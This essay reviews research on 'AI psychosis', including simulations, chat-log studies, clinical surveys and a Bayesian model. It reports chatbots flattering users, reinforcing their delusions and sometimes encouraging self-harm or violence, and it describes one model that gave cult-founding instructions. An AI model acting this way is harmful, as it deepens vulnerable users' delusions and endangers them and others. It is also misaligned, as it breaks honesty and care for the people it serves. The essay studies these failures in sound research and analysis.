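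Some chatbots resist a user's delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a simulated user who treated the chatbot as a soulmate called Johnny. The model refused the name, repeated that it was an AI program, and treated talk of joining it in its world as a possible reference to suicide. It kept offering help as the delusion grew, and by the twelfth turn it was urging the user to call emergency services at once. The process Howard described worked in the user's favour here, because an early refusal also stays in the conversation and makes later refusals more likely.

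The same researchers found a weakness when the danger was less obvious. In one scenario, the user gradually asked for help founding a cult but called it a commune or retreat. Every model did poorly, and at least one gave clear instructions. Lewis's published prompt was also indirect, since it only requested a file and contained no plea for help or threat. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) found four patterns in how models respond as a user's delusions get worse, so chatbots don't seem to all behave the same way in long conversations.

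Chatbots may also do better when they receive a warning. *AI Psychosis* (2026) studied how delusion-related language develops in conversations with chatbots by scoring each user's language. This language built up substantially less when the chatbot's replies took the user's current score into account.

ChatGPT's memory feature could prolong the effect beyond one conversation. A user can normally leave a strange conversation by starting a new one, but with memory, notes from the old chat can become part of the new input. One of Lewis's screenshots reportedly included a notice that ChatGPT's saved memory was full, which makes Max Spero's guess about memory more likely. The notice doesn't show what the notes contained, and they may have had nothing to do with Mirrorthread.

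### Why some readers saw fiction and Lewis did not

None of this explains why so many strangers saw obvious fiction in screenshots that Lewis had presented as proof. John David Pressman, who often writes about the behaviour of language models and posts as jdp, wondered about this too. In *On 'ChatGPT Psychosis' and LLM Sycophancy* (2025), a LessWrong essay, he wrote that he had recognised an imitation of the SCP Foundation at a glance and lost interest.

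Lewis may not have known the wiki, but Pressman doesn't think that is enough to explain Lewis's interest. He accepts that an imitation could fascinate someone who had never seen the original, but the text has so little content beneath its code words that he can't imagine anyone staying interested for long. Many other people have also found deep meaning in a chatbot's output, often in spiritual messages that didn't resemble SCP at all.

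Pressman suggests, more usefully, that people often can't tell which parts of a chatbot are real features. When a user asks a model without web access to search, it may write something that looks like a search, with an invented article and a link that leads nowhere. One person told Pressman that ChatGPT used to have a function for rating its confidence in each claim. No such function had existed, and he concluded that the chatbot had probably been making up the numbers. Someone with the same misunderstanding might mistake a reply with an entry number and an access level for a real database record. This could happen to a healthy person, so it fits Lewis's posts without assuming anything about his state of mind.

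Pressman also disagreed with Krista Thomason, who had written in Psychology Today that ChatGPT was like a fortune teller. Good fortune tellers stay vague and let their clients supply the meaning. Pressman replied that a chatbot does much more, because it picks up details about its user and works them into the story. He thought it was more like a psychic who keeps secret notes on each client. Lewis's screenshots support both of them. The phrase "semantic actor" could mean almost anything, but the reply also named Lewis as the person who had set off the event, whereas the SCP wiki's stories are about imaginary researchers and monsters.

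He proposed that ChatGPT display a list of its real features and warn users that any other interface or document format is made up. He also suggested switching memory off in some conversations at random, so that users would occasionally get a fresh view. The warning would help someone who had mistaken a story for a database, but it might do less for someone who already believed that powerful people were hiding the truth, since they could read it as part of the cover-up.

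Pressman thought isolation mattered as well. Most people talk to chatbots alone, so nobody else notices when a conversation goes wrong, and he wanted more chats to happen where others could see them. Lewis made his chats public on 17 July, and Spero recognised the "SCP-style roleplay" the same day.

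## Cyril Zakka's comparison with shared delusion

Cyril Zakka, a medical doctor and former Stanford researcher who works at the AI company Hugging Face, compared the way a belief passes between a person and a chatbot to folie à deux. Folie à deux, French for "madness of two", is a clinical term for a delusion that passes from one person to someone close to them.

In posts that Wilkins quotes at length, Zakka said he was not a psychiatrist by training. He wrote that recent case reports described people with signs of psychosis whose beliefs an LLM had amplified. He compared this to folie à deux, which he described as one person forming a delusion during a psychotic episode and imposing it on another. In his comparison, the user starts the delusion and the chatbot is "the induced non-dominant person", reflecting the user's beliefs back. He wrote that the non-dominant person's belief often subsides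 once the two are apart.

The name "ChatGPT psychosis" suggests the opposite, that the chatbot gives the delusion to the user. The direction matters for Zakka's point about separation. If the user is the source, the chatbot recovers on separation, as soon as the user starts a new conversation with the memory feature switched off, but the user would still have the delusion.

### A diagnosis from 1877

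The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described the syndrome in 1877. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, a clinical article, sets out their original conditions. The person who first has the delusion, called the primary or inducer, has a psychotic illness and is the more intelligent and dominant of the two. The other person, called the secondary, is mentally sound until they adopt the delusion. The two live closely together with little outside contact, and the secondary's belief fades quickly once the two are separated.

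Later manuals renamed the syndrome. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 listed it as "induced delusional disorder", and the American DSM-IV listed it as "shared psychotic disorder". *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) notes that the current editions, ICD-11 and DSM-5, no longer list it as a separate diagnosis. Zakka was about right when he wrote that it falls under delusional disorders in the DSM-5 but is "not an official classification".

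Lasègue and Falret's description has not held up well. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, searched for cases published from 1993 to 2005 and found 64, of which 42 met their criteria. In line with the old description, all but one of the 42 pairs were close family, most often married couples or sisters, and 27 were socially isolated. But 12 of the secondaries also had another condition, such as schizophrenia or depression. The reviewers suspected that living with the primary had sometimes only triggered an illness the secondary would have developed anyway.

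They also doubted that separation is enough. Only eight of the 42 secondaries were treated by separation alone, and many took antipsychotics or other medication. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, a case report, shows why the effect of separation is hard to isolate. The hospital put the twins in different units and treated both with antipsychotics. The secondary improved markedly and the primary hardly at all, as Lasègue and Falret would have predicted, but the medication may have helped one sister more than the other.

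### What happens when people stop

If Zakka has the roles right, taking the chatbot away should not by itself end the user's delusion, whereas the delusion should often fade if the chatbot is the inducer. Published accounts of recovery could help show which is right, but there are few, and they seldom give enough detail.

Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, started using ChatGPT for office tasks and within weeks believed he was living in a false universe. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article on such cases, his delusion lifted after he asked ChatGPT follow-up questions. If so, he recovered while still talking to the chatbot that supposedly caused the delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* reports, however, that Torres had at some point suspected the chatbot of flattering him and continued to spiral anyway. The two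 accounts could both be true if his doubts took time to weaken the delusion.

Anthony Tan, a software developer in Toronto, spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after he became convinced through ChatGPT that he was living in a simulation. He had stopped eating and doubted that the people around him were real. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, he recalls addressing an old man as "Mr. President" and telling him that his cat was an artificial intelligence. Tan recovered well enough to write about it, but separation from the chatbot may not be the only reason, since a hospital stay can also bring treatment, regular meals and sleep.

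Some people might also have recovered at about the same time whatever they did. Nielsen and Osler think many of the reported cases look like acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions start suddenly and clear up within weeks or even days. Someone with this condition who deletes ChatGPT in the third week and feels better in the fourth will naturally credit the deletion. They offer this only as a hypothesis. Testing it would mean comparing people who stopped using the chatbot with similar people who kept using it.

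Evidence about how the delusions begin is also mixed. Keith Sakata, the psychiatrist who called AI "the trigger" but "not the gun", has described a dozen patients whose recent psychotic episodes involved obsessive chatbot use. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* reports that many already had risk factors such as mental illness, drug use or an infection. Sakata said that AI was "accelerating and intensifying the severity", and he too brought up folie à deux. His patients mostly fit Zakka's account, but all were ill enough to need hospital care, and milder delusions may begin differently.

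Torres, for example, had no history of mental illness. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* first asked a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. It is hard to call that person the source of the delusion in Zakka's sense, since there seems to have been no delusion when the conversation began. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who worked on the study, took a sensible middle view in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, saying that AI "can spark the downward spiral" but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

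### A theory of feedback loops

Ten days after Lewis posted his video, a group that included psychiatrists at Oxford published a longer version of the same comparison. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither the user's vulnerabilities nor the chatbot's flaws alone can explain the cases. Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns in British clinics among patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

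They called the process "bidirectional belief amplification". A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees. The user becomes more certain and says so, and the chatbot agrees more strongly. People who see the chatbot as a friend may find it harder to be sceptical. People with psychosis may be at extra risk because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

The researchers tested the idea by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot. Each simulated user had some degree of paranoia and opened with a worry that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The chatbot had one of six personas, including one that reinforced the paranoia and one that asked curious questions. The two talked for ten turns, and another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

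Across 300 conversations, paranoia spread in both directions. Each extra point of paranoia in a user's message predicted 0.45 of a point more in the chatbot's next reply, and each extra point in the chatbot's message predicted 0.37 more in the user's. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about human minds. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to reinforce the paranoia. But the experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini readily adapts to a paranoid partner, as the chatbot does in Zakka's comparison.

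### A worked example

The mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* shows how little it takes to start such a loop. Its example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. Vaccines are safe, but she starts undecided, at 50%. In each round, she tells the chatbot what she currently suspects, the chatbot replies with one item of news, and she updates her belief by the rules of probability.

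Suppose an item of news is alarming three times out of five if vaccines are dangerous and two times out of five if they are safe. Each alarming item then multiplies the odds that they are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5, and each reassuring item divides the odds by 1.5. If she has heard n more alarming items than reassuring ones:

odds that vaccines are dangerous = 1.5ⁿ

One alarming item raises her confidence from 50% to 60%. A lead of three raises it to 77%, and a lead of six to 92%. With a lead of twelve, the odds are about 130 to 1, so she is more than 99% sure of something false. The researchers use 99% as the point at which someone might act dangerously, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

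An honest chatbot would rarely take her there, because three out of five of its items would be reassuring. A sycophantic one finds or invents an item that supports whatever she has just said. Studies have put the share of sycophantic replies from leading models at between 50% and 70%, so take 60%, with honest replies the rest of the time. If q is her belief that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that fear with probability q, and the chance that the next item is alarming is:

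0.6 × q + 0.4 × 2/5

While she is undecided, this is 46%, which slightly favours the truth. If the first item happens to be alarming, q rises to 60% and the chance of another alarming item rises to 52%. From then on the odds are against her, and each further alarming item makes them worse.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot always flattered, about half the users became at least 99% sure of the false belief. Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped, but it still misled users by choosing which facts to mention. Making users aware that it might be flattering them also helped, but they remained vulnerable.

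Neither party in this model is an inducer. The user starts undecided, and the chatbot doesn't need to know whether vaccines are safe or want to persuade her. The model therefore fits Zakka's comparison poorly, since the comparison requires someone to be deluded from the start.

The model is also a reason to doubt that stopping is enough. A perfectly rational user who quits at 99% confidence stays there, because she learns nothing new. If she then turned to an honest source, every five items would give her an average net gain of only one reassuring item, and she would need about 60 items to become undecided again. Real people forget things and cool off, so a break may do more for them. A good second source can also be much more persuasive than one news item. Allan Brooks had come to believe through ChatGPT that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The New York Times reported in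 August 2025 that he stopped believing this after he asked Google's Gemini about it and it told him the discovery was almost certainly wrong.

### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 real users. About half of them had developed pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. At least 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the model in one of Lewis's screenshots.

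Most of the chatbots' messages to these users showed some sign of sycophancy. The paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas. They also reflected users' feelings back, much as Zakka described. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages.

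The logs also include 69 messages in which participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 17% and a third. One of the participants died by suicide.

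The percentages are approximate because the researchers had an LLM do most of the sorting, and on a sample it agreed with the majority of human raters about 78% of the time. Jared Moore, who led the study, was cautious about what it proved, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

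In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same set of messages to study who was influencing whom. They marked whether each message endorsed a delusion and estimated how much earlier delusional messages raised the odds of later ones. They measured each influence's initial strength and how many of the affected party's turns it took to halve. An influence of 1 in the table multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

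| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had by far the strongest immediate effect. When a user wrote something delusional, the chatbot was very likely to go along with it in its next reply, but this influence was almost gone a few turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. Its effect on its own later messages was the largest on average, because each delusional reply made the next one more likely. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning after the initial push.

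Zakka was therefore right that the chatbot readily takes on the user's belief. But he described it as only reflecting the belief back, and in these logs it did considerably more. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, while users did so in 15.3% of theirs. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their calculations, the result fitted the logs much less well, whereas removing it would have made little difference if the chatbot had been purely passive.

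This also weakens the prediction about separation. A user could be the source of a delusion and still depend on a chatbot to keep it going. In that case, taking the chatbot away might help a good deal, and even starting a new conversation might help.

The study can't prove any of this, because it only tracks which messages tend to follow which. For instance, if a user was sleeping less each week, that could make both sides of the conversation stranger without either affecting the other. An experiment would settle this, but it would require deliberately reinforcing people's delusions, which the researchers rightly call unethical.

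### Whether a chatbot can share a delusion

Nielsen and Osler reject the comparison with folie à deux, criticising the version in which the AI is the inducer. One of their objections is that Lasègue and Falret's inducer is insane, and a chatbot is not. This objection doesn't apply to Zakka's version, in which the inducer is a person.

Nielsen and Osler have another argument that does apply to him. They say a chatbot has no perspective of its own and no stake in how things are. The secondary in folie à deux comes to believe the delusion, which a chatbot can't do if it has no beliefs. They conclude that the comparison "may be more figurative than accurate". Dohnány and colleagues largely concede the point. They use "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play the role of someone with beliefs, and make no strong claims about its inner states.

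The chatbot's lack of beliefs may make things worse for the user, though. A sister or husband who shares someone's delusion still has a separate life, and may one day notice something that doesn't fit. According to Nielsen and Osler, other people's views normally correct our own, and a chatbot that adapts to its user can feel like another person without providing that correction. They worry about what they call "existential drift", in which someone moves into a private reality but, because the chatbot keeps confirming it, feels anchored in a shared one. They think this can happen without psychosis or even a delusion.

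The feedback research doesn't depend on chatbots having beliefs either. The user in the vaccine example would be misled just as badly if the alarming items came from a simple program that searched for whatever matched her last message. Zakka's comparison usefully describes how user and chatbot affect each other, but it is weak as a diagnosis, because the manuals no longer list the syndrome separately and its best-known feature, recovery on separation, is in doubt.

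### The amplification spiral

In June 2026, researchers from King's College London and the Protestant University of Applied Sciences in Germany proposed an account that doesn't use the two roles. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) describes their "amplification spiral", in which three chatbot habits combine: copying the user's way of speaking, producing highly personal content, and avoiding contradicting people. Between humans, a shared way of speaking builds rapport, so a chatbot that picks up a user's private vocabulary may gain more trust than it deserves.

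People have long had delusions about radios, televisions and other machines, but those machines did not respond to them. The researchers argue that a chatbot can help build the delusion by adding details that the user then adopts. They name specific features, so others can measure each one and test whether changing it makes a difference, which is harder to do with Zakka's comparison.

The paper's explanation is still only a hypothesis. The paper stresses that no reported case has established that talking to an AI caused a delusion, according to Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create ‘Amplification Spiral’ that Could Trigger ‘AI Psychosis’*.

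Lewis's screenshots show something like all three habits, since ChatGPT reused his jargon, wrote him into the story and confirmed what he had told it to confirm. But by his own account he had his theory before the chatbot replied. In that respect his case is closer to Zakka's version, in which the idea starts with the user.

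## Eliezer Yudkowsky on who is vulnerable

While Cyril Zakka was concerned with how a belief grows between a user and a chatbot, Eliezer Yudkowsky was more interested in which users this can happen to. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and has warned for many years that AI smarter than people could wipe them out. In posts that Wilkins quotes, he described Lewis as "eaten by ChatGPT" and wrote that this was "not good news about which sort of humans ChatGPT can eat".

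Yudkowsky concluded that the range of people vulnerable to chatbot-linked delusions is somewhat wider than some people had assumed. They had thought that chatbots draw only marginal or already ill users into delusions, but the same thing now seemed to have happened to a successful fund manager.

Yudkowsky granted that Lewis was probably "atypically susceptible for a $2 billion fund manager", and called the episode only "a small iota of bad news" about how good ChatGPT is at producing psychosis. He was angry at the idea that such breakdowns happen only to people whose status is so low that AI companies should be free to break them.

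Wilkins reports that some people in the industry treated the episode as a surprising anomaly, given Lewis's résumé. Anyone surprised by it must have thought that a successful career made such an episode unlikely, though Wilkins doesn't name anyone who held that view, and few people would say it aloud.

### Whether Lewis was the first

According to Wilkins, Max Spero, the AI entrepreneur who had suspected ChatGPT's memory feature, went further and wrote that AI-induced psychosis had never before affected someone "well-respected and high achieving". Nobody could have known that, because no diagnosis of Lewis is public, and successful people who have a breakdown usually have reasons to hide it and the money to do so. At most, Spero could have said that he knew of no earlier public case.

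Clinicians have since described a patient who supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than Lewis does. *You're Not Crazy* (2025), a case report by Joseph Pierre and three colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, concerns a 26-year-old woman with psychosis. Doctors who knew her history diagnosed her, whereas Lewis's diagnosis came from strangers on X. According to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, she was a medical professional who understood how AI works and had never had psychosis before.

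She also had several risk factors. Her family had a history of mental health problems, she took prescription stimulants, and the episode began during a stressful time, after she had been awake for 36 hours. Her knowledge of AI evidently didn't protect her, but the case can't show that she would have become ill if she had been sleeping normally.

### How much one case can show

Wealth and success don't protect people from psychosis. The mathematician John Nash, who shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics, had schizophrenia for decades. Odd beliefs short of psychosis are much more common. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a relative who is happily married, ran a successful business, and has his own theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics. The relative had apparently left the theory alone for years before taking it up again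 with the help of chatbots. Someone who knew only about the recent work might think a chatbot had given him the idea.

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so some rich and successful ones were bound to have a crisis while using it heavily, whether or not the chatbot contributed. It is hard to say how much a single case should change anyone's mind.

To work this out with Bayes' rule, you multiply the odds you gave a hypothesis beforehand by how much more likely the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. All the numbers in this example are invented. On the narrow view, one prominent person in 20,000 has a public and apparently chatbot-related breakdown each year. On the wide view, it is one in 5,000. You start by giving the wide view a 30% chance, and then you hear of a case.

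The result depends on how many prominent people you would have heard about. If there are N of them and each has a yearly risk of r, then:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

| Prominent people you would hear about | Chance of a case, narrow view | Chance of a case, wide view | Ratio | Your confidence in the wide view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 2% | 4.0 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 86% | 2.2 | 49% |
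| 100,000 | 99% | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 30% |

The top row would apply if someone had chosen 100 people in advance, including Lewis, and tracked them, but nobody did. Yudkowsky and Spero heard about Lewis because his posts were alarming enough to spread, and posts by any of thousands of investors, founders and executives could have spread the same way. The lower rows are therefore more realistic, and in the last one the case provides almost no evidence.

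The number of cases also matters. Among 100,000 prominent people, the wide view predicts about 20 public cases a year and the narrow view about five. If Lewis's case were the only one, that would be evidence against the wide view, unless most such crises stay hidden. Lewis's posts may also have had another explanation, so the true ratio is lower than the one in the table.

"A small iota" is therefore a fair description for someone who had thought that success kept people safe, but anyone who already knew that psychosis occurs in every walk of life had little reason to change their mind.

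Wilson Hobbs, the founding engineer at the tax software startup Rivet, asked people who found Lewis's posts crazy to imagine "the thousands of people who aren't high profile" in the same position. He was guessing at the number, but OpenAI published its own figures three months later.

### OpenAI's estimate

On 27 October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It put the share of messages with such signs at 0.01%. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) gives Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users. Together, these imply:

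800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This estimate is separate from the 0.07%, though Health Tech World counts suicidal thoughts among the signs behind that figure. The two groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

To get its estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and used a system that flags conversations. The company warned that its figures might change significantly as its methods improve. It acknowledged in a footnote that the system produces false alarms, but didn't publish an error rate.

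When a condition is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 0.01% of users are in such a state, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of all users (0.009% + 0.06%), and roughly 87% of those flagged would be false alarms. The system could also undercount, because someone can be very ill and still ask ChatGPT only for recipes.

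Some ChatGPT users would have psychotic symptoms even if chatbots had no effect, so even a perfect count of users with symptoms would not show how many people ChatGPT had made ill. About 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, according to a figure Yudkowsky later used. Among 800 million users, that is 24 million people. If each had symptoms for a total of one year during 60 years of adulthood (an assumption made only for the arithmetic), about 400,000 people, or 0.05% of users, would have symptoms in any given week.

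Many of those 400,000 would never mention their symptoms to ChatGPT, so this doesn't explain away OpenAI's figure. But it shows why researchers would need to compare the figure with how often the same signs appear in similar people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI can't make that comparison because it can only count its own users.

### Counts from friends and clinics

Alexander tried to count only the cases that people connected with AI. In a survey whose subject he didn't reveal in advance, he asked readers of his blog whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. He received 4,156 responses, which mentioned 77 cases. Assuming that each respondent knew about 150 such people, he calculated:

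77 ÷ (4,156 × 150) = about 1 in 8,000

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year, since chatbots had been popular for only about a year. To check the method, he also asked respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers gave rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. The check is only partly reassuring, because people are more likely to know a friend's name than to know about a friend's delusions.

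Sixty of the cases had a usable description and seemed to fit the label at least loosely. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Another 19 people had a different major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen had no known risk factor and had picked up strange ideas but were otherwise mostly normal. Only six seemed fully psychotic with no known risk factor. Alexander therefore put the rate of AI psychosis in the strict sense at one tenth of his first estimate, or 1 in 100,000 people a year.

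The 22 people without known risk factors matter most for Yudkowsky's argument. They make up more than a third of the 60, so people without an obvious weakness seem to be affected too, but usually less severely. Some may have had risk factors that their friends didn't know about.

In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but it never came. Other clinicians have seen more cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told The New York Times. One psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California had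 evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in the previous year, and thought chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them.

A survey of the Society of Digital Psychiatry in early 2026 asked members whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced. A third of the 93 who answered said they had come across such a case. *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, published by JMIR Publications, confusingly describes these patients as people using AI "for mental-health purposes", a far larger group. About 62% called the idea of AI psychosis misleading but concerning, and fewer than one in ten called it overblown. People who join a society for digital psychiatry probably notice chatbots more than other clinicians do.

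Medical records avoid some of these problems because staff wrote them for other reasons. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made an illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, and delusions were among the most common problems. That is 0.07% of the patients, which matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence. The Danish researchers counted patients over almost three years, and staff hadn't routinely asked about chatbots, so the records could easily leave out most cases. The researchers also found 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed good for their mental health.

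The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to them. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the results support his hypothesis that chatbots can do significant harm to people with mental illness. The results are consistent with that hypothesis, but nobody knows how those 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot.

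### Trigger, amplifier or subject of the delusion

Torous and two colleagues have proposed sorting cases by the part the chatbot played. It is a catalyst if it sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it, and an amplifier if it worsens an existing illness. It is a co-author if it helps develop a story that leads to risky actions. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin. The chatbot can also be the object of the delusion, as when someone developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away probably wouldn't stop that person's schizophrenia.

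Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about catalysts, which Torous considers very rare and hard to prove from press reports. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) applied the four categories to records at Vanderbilt. Of 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, it classified 28 as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with a chatbot, and 17 had used one without apparent harm. The chatbot was most often an amplifier, in 64% of the AI psychosis cases.

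This is the medical center where 61% of cases involved a first episode of psychosis. The two results are compatible, because a first episode often builds over months, and a chatbot can amplify symptoms that no doctor has seen. Most of the cases also date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers point out that GPT-4o was more sycophantic, but ChatGPT was also gaining users during those years, and doctors were becoming more likely to record that a patient used it.

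Schizophrenia usually develops in adolescence or early adulthood, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) notes that people of this age also use generative AI the most. Many young people will therefore, by coincidence, become ill while using a chatbot a lot.

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, the month of Lewis's posts. They used a standard questionnaire to identify people with early signs of psychosis. Those at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried generative AI, but 22% of users in this group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of other users. Nearly half of the elevated-risk group regarded AI as a therapist, about twice the share in the low-risk group, and 18% agreed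 that AI had helped them discover "hidden or secret truths about the world", compared with 4%.

Some of the survey's questions would flag healthy people. One statement was that AI companies' systems use their users' data to influence world events, which many people might believe for ordinary political reasons. Buck and Maheux also say their survey can't show whether heavy chatbot use or symptoms came first. Heavy use might worsen symptoms, or people with symptoms might turn to chatbots for company. Loneliness or lack of sleep could lead to both.

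Case reports have a similar difficulty establishing cause. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Headlines have sometimes overstated the research. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, describes a paper that linked extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", but the article's headline describes chatbots as apparently "causing" the harm.

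Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's flaws, such as sycophancy. Torous's warning signs include conversations of thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps the use of voice instead of text. He also mentions staying up all night, isolation and a family history of psychosis. Several of these can change within a week, and none depends much on income. If this is right, it makes little sense to divide people permanently into the vulnerable and the safe, as in the view Yudkowsky attacked.

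Better evidence would come from following people over time. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford have planned a study that compares patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The study could at least show whether symptoms tend to come before or after heavy chatbot use.

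### Psychosis as evidence about alignment

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, treated such cases as evidence about the much larger problem of AI alignment, which is making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. They made this argument in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chatbots encourage delusions even though the same chatbots can explain why this is wrong and their developers are trying to stop it. If asked whether it should tell someone close to psychosis that they are a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe, ChatGPT will say no, but in a long conversation it may tell them that anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training can give a model knowledge of right and wrong without making it act on that knowledge. They don't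 argue that small harms today will grow into larger ones, but they think the same gap in a much more powerful AI could be catastrophic.

They anticipated the reply that these users were about to break down anyway. They describe a man called John who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful and then does it to his own friends. They argue that nobody should give John great power, even if all his friends were unusually fragile. This answers that objection well, because the alignment argument depends only on the chatbot's behaviour. It holds even if chatbots turn out never to cause psychosis on their own.

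The behaviour is well documented, including in the chat logs of 19 users discussed with Zakka's comparison. *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users psychotic ideations* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that every version of ChatGPT tested in a *JAMA Psychiatry* study gave some inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to psychotic prompts. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even the chatbot that helped Allan Brooks give up his mathematical discovery gave delusional responses when journalists tested it.

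The main objection is that all this may be the result of ordinary bad training, not a sign of strange inner drives. John knows that his friends are ill when he flatters them, but a chatbot that correctly answers a general question about psychosis may still fail to recognise it in a user who is excited about prime numbers. Flattery is also what one would expect from a system that developers train partly on users' ratings. When OpenAI announced GPT-5, it admitted that making a model less sycophantic can lower user satisfaction. On this view, developers got what they rewarded, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that "you don't get what you train for".

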